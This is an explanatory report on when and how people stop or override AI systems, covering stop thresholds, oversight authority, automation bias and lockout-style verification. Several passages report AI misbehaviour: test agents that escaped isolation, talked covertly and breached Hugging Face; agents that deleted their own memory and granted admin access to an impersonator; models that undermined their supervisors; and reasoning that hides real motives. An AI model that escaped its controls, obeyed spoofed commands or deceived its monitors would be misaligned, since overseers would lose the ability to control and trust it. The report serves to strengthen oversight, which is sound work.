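The formula compares only stopping now with carrying on, so it leaves out the option of a quick check first. Suppose p is 10%. Stopping at once wastes an expected €3,600. If checking the bank's records would resolve the question in one minute, checking first has an expected cost of 10% of €3,000, or €300. But that cost rises by €300 a minute and equals the cost of an immediate stop after 12 minutes, so a check before a stop needs a time limit.

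The formula also treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a small loss that is certain. A company that would go bankrupt from €11.7 million in duplicate payments should stop the system well below the calculated threshold. It is hard to estimate p for a new tool, which has no record of past faults. Perez warns that an AI agent may corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it, so the agent's own report that it is working properly should not lower the estimate. Frequent needless stops may also make staff slower to respond to the next alarm, an effect that is easy to leave out of C.

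The biggest problem with the formula arises when the loss falls on someone else. If the company suspends the ranking tool, it loses some of the recruiter's time, while the tool's bias mostly harms applicants. If the company counted only its own money and expected no lawsuit, the loss L would be zero and the threshold 100%, so it would never suspend the tool. It has to put a value on an unfair rejection before it can use the formula. A simpler approach is to decide how many unfair rejections it will tolerate and derive the limit from that number.

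### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI introduced a time limit on checking after its agents breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability in an environment designed to isolate them.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board, and that agents had internet access they should not have had. OpenAI's technical report adds that a security alert on 27 June led staff to one of the hacking tests, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, staff took the affected software offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling that response did not realise how significant the messages between agents were.

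On 19 July, another alert sounded at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests more than five and a half hours later, at 17:37. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI has connected its monitors to a system that aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page, and is setting clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

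Under the new rule, the on-call team would need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June it let one continue because it saw no need to stop it. The rule has much the same effect as a low threshold in the formula, but doesn't require anyone to calculate a probability at night.

The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, along with its actions. OpenAI already used them on much of its training and internal coding, but not on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after the event and used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitor for its investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that a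 model's written reasoning does not always reflect the real reasons for its actions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to reduce this risk.

Paging staff earlier might also have made little difference by itself, since staff had investigated the June alert and let the test run. The new default is probably the more important reform, though OpenAI has not published data on how often staff follow it.

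Thirty minutes per step is too long for the invoice agent, because the company would lose €180,000 if notification and checking each took that long. Limits of two minutes for notification and five for checking would reduce the loss to €21,000. The limit for checking the ranking tool could be several days, because six places a week are at stake and an analyst needs time to examine the totals.

### Who may pause and who may deactivate

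The person who notices a fault often lacks the authority to act on it. California addressed this problem with a rule for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant. The rule, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, allows any employee, including contractors' employees, to recommend that the operator in charge of a unit partly or completely shut it down because of a safety hazard. The operator in charge may order the shutdown.

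The employer must document every recommendation and every shutdown. An operator can still reject a worker's advice, but the advice will be on record if something goes wrong. Employees may also report hazards anonymously, and the employer must answer written reports within 30 days. A proposed amendment, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025), would leave these provisions unchanged.

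Refineries reserve the order for a qualified operator because of the dangers of a badly handled shutdown. Pausing the invoice agent is much safer if its designers have prepared a safe state, so the company can let more people do it directly:

| Action | Who may take it | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Report a suspected fault | Anyone, including temporary staff and suppliers | None |
| Pause the agent | Anyone in the accounts department, or the IT person on call | None; they inform the finance director afterwards |
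| Deactivate the agent | The IT person on call | The finance director's, except when an attack or continuing losses make waiting dangerous |

Under this arrangement, the accountant could have paused the agent at 16:12 and spoken to the finance director afterwards. Deactivation requires more caution, but there is usually time to ask for approval once a pause has stopped the losses.

The recruiter may be the wrong person to rely on to stop the ranking tool, because only the analyst who adds up the ten-week totals can see the bias. The analyst should therefore be able to suspend the tool for every vacancy. If she can only send a report to the recruitment department, the department may put filling vacancies ahead of acting on the report.

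Letting more people stop the system increases the risk of misuse. Perez writes that Washington's transit authority kept quiet about the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. London's railways instead fine anyone who activates an emergency system "without reasonable cause". An office can penalize misuse more easily because its software can record who pressed the button.

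The company needs separate arrangements for nights, because the invoice agent could make 1,800 duplicate payments worth €2.7 million between 18:00 and 09:00. The company could switch it off every evening with little disruption if suppliers don't expect overnight payments. If the agent has to run, someone with the authority and access to stop it must be on call, with a deputy in case that person doesn't answer. After an attack on its systems, Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). A small company that can't staff an on-call rota could have the gateway halt the agent if nobody answers an alert within ten minutes, which would limit the loss after the alert to €30,000.

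People with authority to stop the system may still hesitate if they expect punishment for being wrong. At the 4% threshold, as many as 24 out of 25 stops could prove needless. If the company blames the accountant for a needless stop but blames the software for duplicate payments, doing nothing is safer for her, even when she should stop the system according to the formula.

Existing legal protection mostly covers people who report a danger. Perez notes that California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against safety staff who report certain catastrophic risks, and that the EU protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. None of these protections would clearly help an accountant who halted payments by mistake, and the Platform Work Directive's protection applies only to platforms.

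Her employer therefore has to provide the protection itself. It could promise in writing not to discipline anyone who stops a tool in good faith, even if the tool turns out not to be faulty, and to charge the cost of the stop to a central budget instead of her department's. The promise need not cover someone who stops the agent to settle a quarrel with a supplier.

### Why stop commands need authentication

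If anyone can stop an agent by claiming to be in charge, an attacker can too. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers tested impersonation on an agent they reached through Discord, a messaging service. One researcher changed his display name to that of the agent's owner, Chris. In the channel where he and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that his account's permanent ID had not changed and refused his requests.

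He then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent could not see the earlier conversation there, and it accepted him as its owner. It complied with a request to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave him administrative access. In another test, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow rules in a document he could edit. He later added a "security test day" to the rules, and the agent tried to get other agents to shut down.

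These demonstrations involved only a few agents, so they do not show how often such tricks work. But even a model that is harder to fool has this weakness, because anyone can type a display name and the name does not show who typed it. *Agents of Chaos* suggests giving the agent its owner's permanent account ID, but notes that this works only on services with stable IDs and that other systems need cryptographic proof of identity or several independent checks.

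Perez goes further and argues that the agent should neither judge whether a command is valid nor be able to disable the mechanism that enforces it. In the invoice example, the accountant would press a button in a separate program. That program would check her login and her right to pause the agent, then set the stop flag at the gateway. The agent would never receive the command, so no one could trick it into stopping or persuade it to keep running.

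Authentication takes time, however, and each minute lost to a forgotten password costs €3,000. The company can set the strength of each check according to the damage an impostor could do. An accountant who is already logged in should be able to pause the agent with one click, since a false pause costs about €4,000. Deactivation could require a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone. Restarting the agent should require at least as strong a check, because an attacker who has taken control of the agent would most want to undo the stop.

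Staff should also verify stop orders from outside the company, since an email that appears to come from a regulator or the bank could be an attempt to disrupt it. They should call the supposed sender on a number they already have. If the message describes a plausible danger, they can pause the agent while they check.

### What has stopped AI systems in practice

Perez's incident study also measured how often people stop harmful AI systems and how they do it. He started with 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the cases. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

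No stop occurred in 972 of these, or about 80%. Perez counts only interruptions, so withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not qualify. In 2016, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, then resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the case still counts as one without a stop.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
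|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 |
| **All stops** | **241** |

Built-in cutoffs accounted for 13% of the stops. In the rest, an organisation decided to act, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 within a day of its first racist posts.

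Perez also asked what could have stopped the other 972 cases. In 340, someone had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. Authority was missing in 92% of the cases involving economic harm and 83% of those involving informational harm, such as false or defamatory content. It was missing in only 20% of the cases involving physical harm and 14% of those involving agentic systems.

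The missing authority was usually the power to make someone else stop using a system. Perez's example is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. People had documented its inaccuracy and racial bias for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it. An employer has an easier task because it can give its own staff authority over its own tools without a new law.

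These figures are uncertain. The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.47), on what stopped the system in 80% (0.46), and on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60% (0.32). Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Perez explains that it tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. He also reviewed 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification in five.

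The finding about authority depends heavily on one rule. Perez instructed the models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, and each model cited that rule in more than 300 of the 506 cases. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is detecting such content would classify many of those cases as technical. This objection applies less to the contrast with physical harm and agentic systems, because few of those cases involve deepfakes.

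The database is biased because it contains only publicly reported incidents, half of them from 2024 or later. It over-represents visible harms, such as deepfakes, compared with less visible ones, such as a skewed shortlist. It also misses most cases in which someone successfully stopped a system. If an accountant halts an agent after one duplicate payment, nobody is likely to report it, so the true proportion of faults that someone stops may be well above 20%.

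The evidence on workplace agents is even more limited. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technical means to stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents.

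## Whether people override when they should

A person may have a working stop button, permission to press it and enough time, yet still not decide to press it, which Perez calls a "decision failure". People also overrule machines that are right, so a company that only urges its staff to intervene more may end up with more errors.

### A button that nobody pressed

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about twelve people passed him. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

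The riders needed no permission or expertise to press the button. Two of them briefly pulled at McCluskey before moving on, so at least those two saw that something was wrong. They may not have known about the button, or may not have thought of it.

Particle's *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death* reports that the transit authority then used station screens to show riders where the buttons are and tell them to press one in an emergency. On 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person ahead of her pressed the button, and Perez writes that this happened within about two minutes. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) describes a case in June in which passers-by also stopped an escalator.

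The campaign may have helped, but two rescues are too few to prove it. People had also learned about the button from news of the death, and the rider in July was right in front of the woman who fell. Still, showing every clerk where to find the invoice agent's pause button takes very little effort.

### Why pilots land when the rules say not to

An approach is unstable if, for example, the aircraft's speed or rate of descent is outside the airline's limits close to the runway. The crew should then go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing and trying again. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that crews do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) says that about 4% of all approaches are unstable. In every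 10,000 approaches, therefore, about 400 are unstable, and crews continue about 388 of them.

To find out why, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots about their own recent approaches. If a pilot had both gone around and continued an unstable approach, the researchers chose at random which one to ask about, so that they could compare the two decisions fairly. The pilots generally underestimated the risk, communicated poorly in the cockpit, and considered the official limits unrealistic.

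Only 164 of the 880 visits to the survey page for the pilots' managers led to a completed survey (19%), compared with 34% for the pilots' own, much longer survey. Blajev and Curtis take this as a sign that managers were not engaged with the problem, though it also means that the managers who did answer may not be typical.

Ignoring the rule to go around when an approach is unstable is not always a mistake. Pilots reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, and Blajev and Curtis argue that crews should go around only when continuing is riskier. But most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, and each safe landing makes the rule look less necessary. An accountant who has ignored ten alerts without any loss will likewise find the eleventh easier to ignore.

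### A familiar explanation for an alarm

The operators at DuPont's La Porte plant who blamed high pressure on a familiar problem in 2014 did respond to the alarms, but only in the usual way, by draining the vent pipes. An incinerator the company installed in 2011 had caused liquid to collect in the pipes, which often raised the pressure. Draining them "just became a normal response", an investigator said in *Chemical Safety Board Uncovers Flaws at the DuPont Insecticide Plant*, from the US agency that investigates chemical accidents.

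In the days before the accident, staff had been trying to clear a blocked pipe elsewhere. EHS Today's *Chemical Safety Board Uncovers Flaws at the DuPont Insecticide Plant* explains that, on the night of the accident, they did not realise they had succeeded and that a toxic chemical was flowing again. Two workers went to drain the vent pipes and released the chemical into the building. CSB (2019) found that four colleagues answered their distress call and two of them also died.

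The same thing could easily happen in the accounts department. Suppose one supplier reuses old invoice numbers, and the checking program raises a false alarm each time. After twenty false alarms, the accountant will probably blame the next one on a reused number too, even if the agent has started paying invoices twice. An alert that shows the earlier payment next to the new one would let her tell a reused number from a double payment without relying on habit.

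### Watching for something that rarely happens

Attention fades when little happens. Norman Mackworth showed this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), which reports an experiment prompted by radar operators' missed signals. Volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour.

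Rarity itself makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

The invoice agent makes 960 payments in an eight-hour day, so an accountant who approves every payment has 30 seconds for each decision. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, she will see about one error a day. Making the agent more reliable makes her task harder, because she sees even fewer errors. She would do better to review only the payments that a simple program flags, provided the program does not miss too many errors.

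A capable AI system may also benefit from its overseer's inattention. Perez describes experiments in which models tried to undermine the people supervising them. The models succeeded as much because their supervisors became inattentive and trusting as because the models were skilful.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, describes an early experiment in which people flew a simulated aircraft with or without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The computer was highly but not perfectly reliable, and people who had it did worse at monitoring than people who did not.

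*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the accountant approves a duplicate because the agent has marked it "verified". In an error of omission, a person misses a problem the machine did not flag. She might stop checking bank details herself because the agent normally warns her when they change.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen that requires one click to accept but a five-field form to reject would therefore lead even a careful accountant to accept too often.

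### Overruling a machine that is right

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use its forecasts, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. This matters for oversight because an overseer's job is to look for the machine's mistakes.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 recommendations from an AI tool, of which 50 are wrong:

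| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overturns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The reviewer corrects 60% of the 50 wrong recommendations, which leaves 20 errors. The reviewer also accepts almost 96% of the right recommendations, but overriding the rest adds 40 errors, so the total rises from 50 to 60.

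Let e be the tool's error rate, c the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of right ones that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only when:

c × e > w × (1 − e)

With e at 5% and c at 60%, w has to be below about 3.2%. The reviewer's rate is 4.2%. Whether the same reviewer helps depends on the tool:

| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Corrected | Right ones overturned | Errors after review |
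|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 41 | 49 |
| 50 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 60 | 38 | 78 |

This reviewer improves the results when the tool is wrong more than about 6.6% of the time, and worsens them when the tool is more accurate than that. A company that upgrades its tool should therefore measure its reviewers again, even if their skill has not changed.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment on pretrial decisions in which Green and Chen (2019) found a similar result. Participants assessed defendants with or without an algorithm's risk score. Even those who saw the score predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone.

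Counting errors is enough only if they are equally serious. If the 1,000 recommendations are payments, each missed duplicate costs €1,500, while holding a correct payment until the next day might cost €20. Catching 30 duplicates then saves €45,000, and wrongly holding 40 correct payments costs €800, so the review is well worthwhile. For a shortlist of fixed length, the two errors are closer in seriousness, because giving one applicant an unjustified place takes a place from another.

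A common shortcut is to measure how often people agree with the tool. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias this way. In the example, the reviewer agrees with the tool 93% of the time and leaves 60 errors. A perfect reviewer would agree 95% of the time and leave none, while someone who accepted everything would agree 100% of the time and leave 50. The agreement rate alone is therefore a poor measure of whether oversight works.

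*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, discusses a better measure. People give their own answer before seeing the machine's, and the researchers count how often wrong advice turns a correct answer into a wrong one. This distinguishes deferring to the machine from agreeing with it for good reasons, but researchers need a separate count of how often people wrongly reject good advice.

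### Experiments with people who oversee AI

Hiring experiments give little reason to expect the recruiter to correct a biased ranking. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose among job candidates in 1,526 scenarios, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, people favoured that group in up to 90% of cases.

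Professionals also failed to correct bias. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany, published as *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. In interviews, they said that they put their companies' interests ahead of fairness and that they wanted guidance on when to override.

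Research in public administration is less consistent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people are more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. They found no such tendency in two experiments with 605 and 904 people in the Netherlands. In the larger one, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whichever source it came from. The stereotype effect did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, but that experiment took place shortly after a national scandal about a discriminatory algorithm, which had probably made officials more careful.

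Overseers' behaviour can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites work by Stevenson (2018) on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later gradually returned to their earlier practice. A company that measures its overseers only in their first month could therefore get a misleading result.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All could consult advice from a language model on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. Part of the gap comes from lacking the correct advice that the others received, and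 the experiment did not measure how well the doctors would have done alone.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants identified something, saw an AI system's contrary suggestion, and could then change their answer. One group switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%, with only 20 such switches in the second group. A difference this large is a reason for a company to test its own staff rather than rely on a figure from an experiment on other people.

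Experiments may make automation bias look stronger than it is among people doing their real jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. The studies that did find bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence for it.

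Expertise helps when an expert can recognise an error in a single case. A pathologist can re-examine a slide, and an accountant can check an earlier payment. The ranking tool's bias is not visible in any single application, so even an excellent recruiter cannot recognise it there. This may be why the hiring professionals in the European Commission's experiment did no better with a discriminatory system than with a fair one.

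### How often users interrupt agents

Field data on overriding come mainly from software development. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), reprinted by The Greek Courier, examines how people use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. New users do so in roughly 20% of sessions. The share exceeds 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary of the study on the website jc-aiwiki.

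Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does after each message. Experienced users appear to switch from checking every step to watching for trouble. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that they interrupt more when something seems unusual.

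This is encouraging, since experienced users might have stopped paying attention. However, they may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if their vigilance had not improved. The rates also do not measure how many interruptions were justified, or how often users failed to interrupt when they should have. In the reviewer example, this would be like counting the 70 overturned recommendations without separating the 30 from the 40.

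The habit could be costly with the invoice agent. A programmer can usually undo a bad code change, so stopping the agent afterwards may be soon enough, but a payment is harder to recover. The longest turns in Anthropic's data grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes in three months. In 45 minutes, the invoice agent could make 90 duplicate payments worth €135,000.

### Pressure to continue and fear of blame

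Even an overseer who recognises a fault may have reasons not to act on it. If the recruiter's manager judges him by how quickly he fills vacancies, the time he spends rereading applications counts against him. Bonuses can have a similar effect. CSB found that the bonus scheme at La Porte may have discouraged workers from reporting injuries, incidents and near misses.

Mishal Khan's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (2026) describes a California bill that would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version also banned performance metrics that could pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations. Without that ban, workers with the authority to override could still lose a bonus for using it.

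Overseers may also take the blame for faults they could not have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. On the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface*, Johann Laux, who studies human oversight at Oxford, gives the example of two Boeing crashes. People first blamed the pilots, but an automated system had kept pushing the planes' noses down.

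Fear of blame can make an accountant hesitate to halt payments, but if she expects blame only for missing a duplicate, she will block anything that looks odd, and her w will rise. If the rules don't make clear whether she may stop the agent at all, she will probably ask someone else first.

### Whether oversight can work

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He concluded that people cannot perform the checks these policies expect, and that the policies let governments justify using flawed algorithms by pointing to a safeguard that does not work. Laux notes that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human oversees it, so an ineffective overseer creates misplaced trust.

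Green would require a public body to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm. Perez argues that oversight is the wrong place to start because it requires a human where the human is the weakest link. He also argues that it is sometimes safer for a machine to stop itself first and then call a person.

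Sterz and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful, though they do not deny that oversight often fails. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that it can be effective if the overseer meets four conditions. Applied to the two invented examples, these give different results:

| Condition | Accountant | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Power to affect the system and its results | Yes, if she may pause the agent | Partly; he can change a shortlist but not the tool |
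| Access to the relevant information | Yes, if she can see the bank's records | No; one week's ranking does not reveal the bias |
| Self-control | Doubtful late on a Friday, after hundreds of approvals | Usually |
| Suitable intentions | Yes, unless her targets reward speed | Doubtful, if his targets reward filling vacancies quickly |

Green and Sterz and colleagues disagree largely about what to conclude when oversight fails. Green puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the algorithm, and counts poor evidence against using it. Sterz and colleagues offer a way to identify what is missing, which an employer may be able to supply. The accountant needs a pause button, a view of the bank's records and shorter shifts. The recruiter cannot get the information he lacks by trying harder, which is another reason to leave the oversight of bias to the analyst. Both cases still need the evidence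 Green demands, because a company can meet all four conditions on paper and have an overseer who misses half of the errors.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer is one of the better-supported remedies. *Trusting the Tool* reports that it reduces over-reliance. Each week, the recruiter could choose from a random sample of 30 unranked applications and then compare his choices with the tool's. Reviewing all 1,000 applicants this way would remove most of the reason for having the tool.

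Explanations are less reliable. According to the same paper, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can easily check "Possible duplicate of a payment made on 3 March" if it comes with a link to the bank record. An explanation such as "Strong leadership potential" is hard to check and may just make a poor ranking more persuasive.

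The experiment with 2,784 people supports making it as easy to correct the AI as to accept its output. The accountant should be able to reject a payment with one click and give her reasons later. This change may also increase needless rejections, so the company should track the rates of both needed and needless rejections after changing the screen.

Training has a mixed record. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. General instruction about AI's limits may be less useful than practice with actual mistakes, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including cases where the trainer knows the AI's output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people's early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, so new overseers should see some of its failures in their first few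 days. Laux proposes testing whether overseers behave as their instructions intend, though he concedes that this is slow and expensive.

Giving overseers more time does not reliably help either. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that studies disagree on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, and that the effect may depend on the task. Giving overseers fewer tasks at once has somewhat better support, since most research associates the bias with multitasking. But the bias also occurs when people have a single task, perhaps because the machine's output is hard to check.

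In aviation, Blajev and Curtis thought automatic warnings of an unstable approach might be the most effective single remedy. They also recommended that managers set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. These proposals rest on surveys and expert judgement rather than trials, but they address problems that pilots reported. An accounts manager could likewise ask staff about every alert they dismissed and change any alert that was usually wrong.

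Seeded errors are mistakes planted to test whether the overseer catches them. Airports similarly add images of fictitious weapons to luggage scans. Seeding makes errors less rare, which should help if the X-ray experiment applies to office work, but there is little evidence that it keeps reviewers of AI alert. Its more certain benefit is that it makes missed errors easier to measure. In the reviewer example, the 20 missed errors are scattered among 930 accepted recommendations, so a random sample of 100 would contain only about two. The company already knows where the planted errors are, so it can check directly whether the reviewer caught them.

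The company needs to plant enough invoices with errors to estimate how often the reviewer catches them. If the reviewer catches 60 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If the reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true rate could be from about 40% to 80%. A program must also remove every planted invoice before it reaches the bank, whatever the reviewer decides.

Planted errors measure c but not w, and a reviewer who knows about them may start rejecting anything doubtful. To measure w, a second person can recheck the 70 recommendations that the reviewer overturned, without knowing which answer came from the tool. This takes much less work than rechecking all 1,000, and it would show that 40 of the 70 were correct.

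## How to confirm that the system is off

Pressing a stop button doesn't prove that the system has stopped. On the first Friday in the invoice example, the administrator cancelled the agent's credential at 16:22, but six more duplicate payments left the bank over the next three minutes. Maintenance workers have long faced the same uncertainty, because someone who reaches into a machine that only looks off can lose an arm.

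### Lockout

Lockout means using a lock to hold a machine's energy supply in the "off" position while people work on it. In the United States, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019) requires six steps in a fixed order. OSHA (1989) expected the rule to prevent about 122 deaths a year when it first issued it. Each step has an equivalent in software:

| Step | Machine | Invoice agent |
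|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The worker learns what energy the machine uses and how to control it | IT staff look up the agent's credentials, tools and helper agents |
| Shut down | The worker stops the machine in an orderly way | The agent gets 30 seconds to finish its current payment and ledger entry |
| Isolate | The worker opens the circuit breaker or closes the valve | IT staff cancel the agent's credentials at the bank and the ledger |
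| Lock | A padlock holds the breaker open | A block prevents anyone from issuing the agent a new credential |
| Release what is stored | The worker drains pressure and lowers raised parts | IT staff withdraw waiting orders and cancel scheduled tasks |
| Verify | The worker tries to start the machine | IT staff try a harmless payment and expect a refusal |

Under the rule, a breaker or valve counts as isolation because it physically blocks the energy, but a push button does not, because it only sends a signal to the machine's controls. A pause button on the agent's own screen has the same weakness, because it works only if the software behind it does. Cancelling the credential at the bank is more like opening the breaker, because it does not depend on that software.

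Some equipment has no place for a lock, so workers attach a warning tag instead. OSHA requires employers to teach them that a tag does not physically restrain the equipment and may create a false sense of security. An email asking colleagues not to restart the agent has the same weakness, because someone who missed it can still restart the server.

Each lock shows who applied it, and normally only that person may remove it. When several people work on one machine, each adds a personal lock to a shared device, so the machine can't start until the last of them has finished. A company could build this into its gateway by letting each person place a named hold on the agent. The administrator might finish his repair on Monday morning while the accountant is still comparing the ledger with the bank's records. Her hold would keep the agent off even after he removed his. (Restarting it would still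 need separate approval.)

If a worker has gone home, the employer may remove their lock only after checking that the worker has left the site and making reasonable efforts to contact them. The employer must also make sure the worker knows the lock has been removed before they resume work there. An office needs a similar exception for when the accountant who placed a hold is off sick, or staff will bypass the hold.

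### Three conditions for "off"

An AI tool is off when it meets three conditions:

- **No new actions.** The tool starts nothing.
- **No working access.** No other system accepts its credentials, tokens or open log-ins.
- **No residual activity.** Nothing it started earlier is still running or waiting to run.

A tool can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A paused agent starts nothing new but keeps its access. At 16:23 on that Friday, the bank would have refused a new order from the agent while still carrying out earlier ones. An agent without access may also keep requesting payments, and these would go out once someone restored the credential. A pause needs to meet only the first and third conditions.

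| Condition | Evidence for the invoice agent | Evidence for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| No new actions | The gateway's log shows no new requests | A made-up application receives no score |
| No working access | The bank and the ledger refuse its credentials | The applicant database refuses its log-in |
| No residual activity | The bank holds no orders from it, and no helper or scheduled task remains | No automatic rejections are waiting to go out, and no copied rankings are in use |

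The last item is the hardest to confirm. IT staff can search shared folders for exported rankings, but that search won't find a printout on a recruiter's desk, so the company has to ask the recruiters.

### Why a status page is not enough

All the evidence in the table comes from outside the tool. A status page shows only what the tool reports about itself. In Khan's tests, some frameworks reported a run as cancelled while one of its actions could still take effect.

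A safety consultant asked OSHA whether workers could verify a lockout using a similar indicator for machines, a set of small lights wired to the disconnect switch that lit up when current was present. OSHA (2012) said no. The lights could serve as an extra sign that the switch was open, but the worker still had to take an active step, such as trying to start the machine. Workers can tell from switches and lights that someone has carried out the earlier steps, but in most cases they need a test to find out whether those steps worked.

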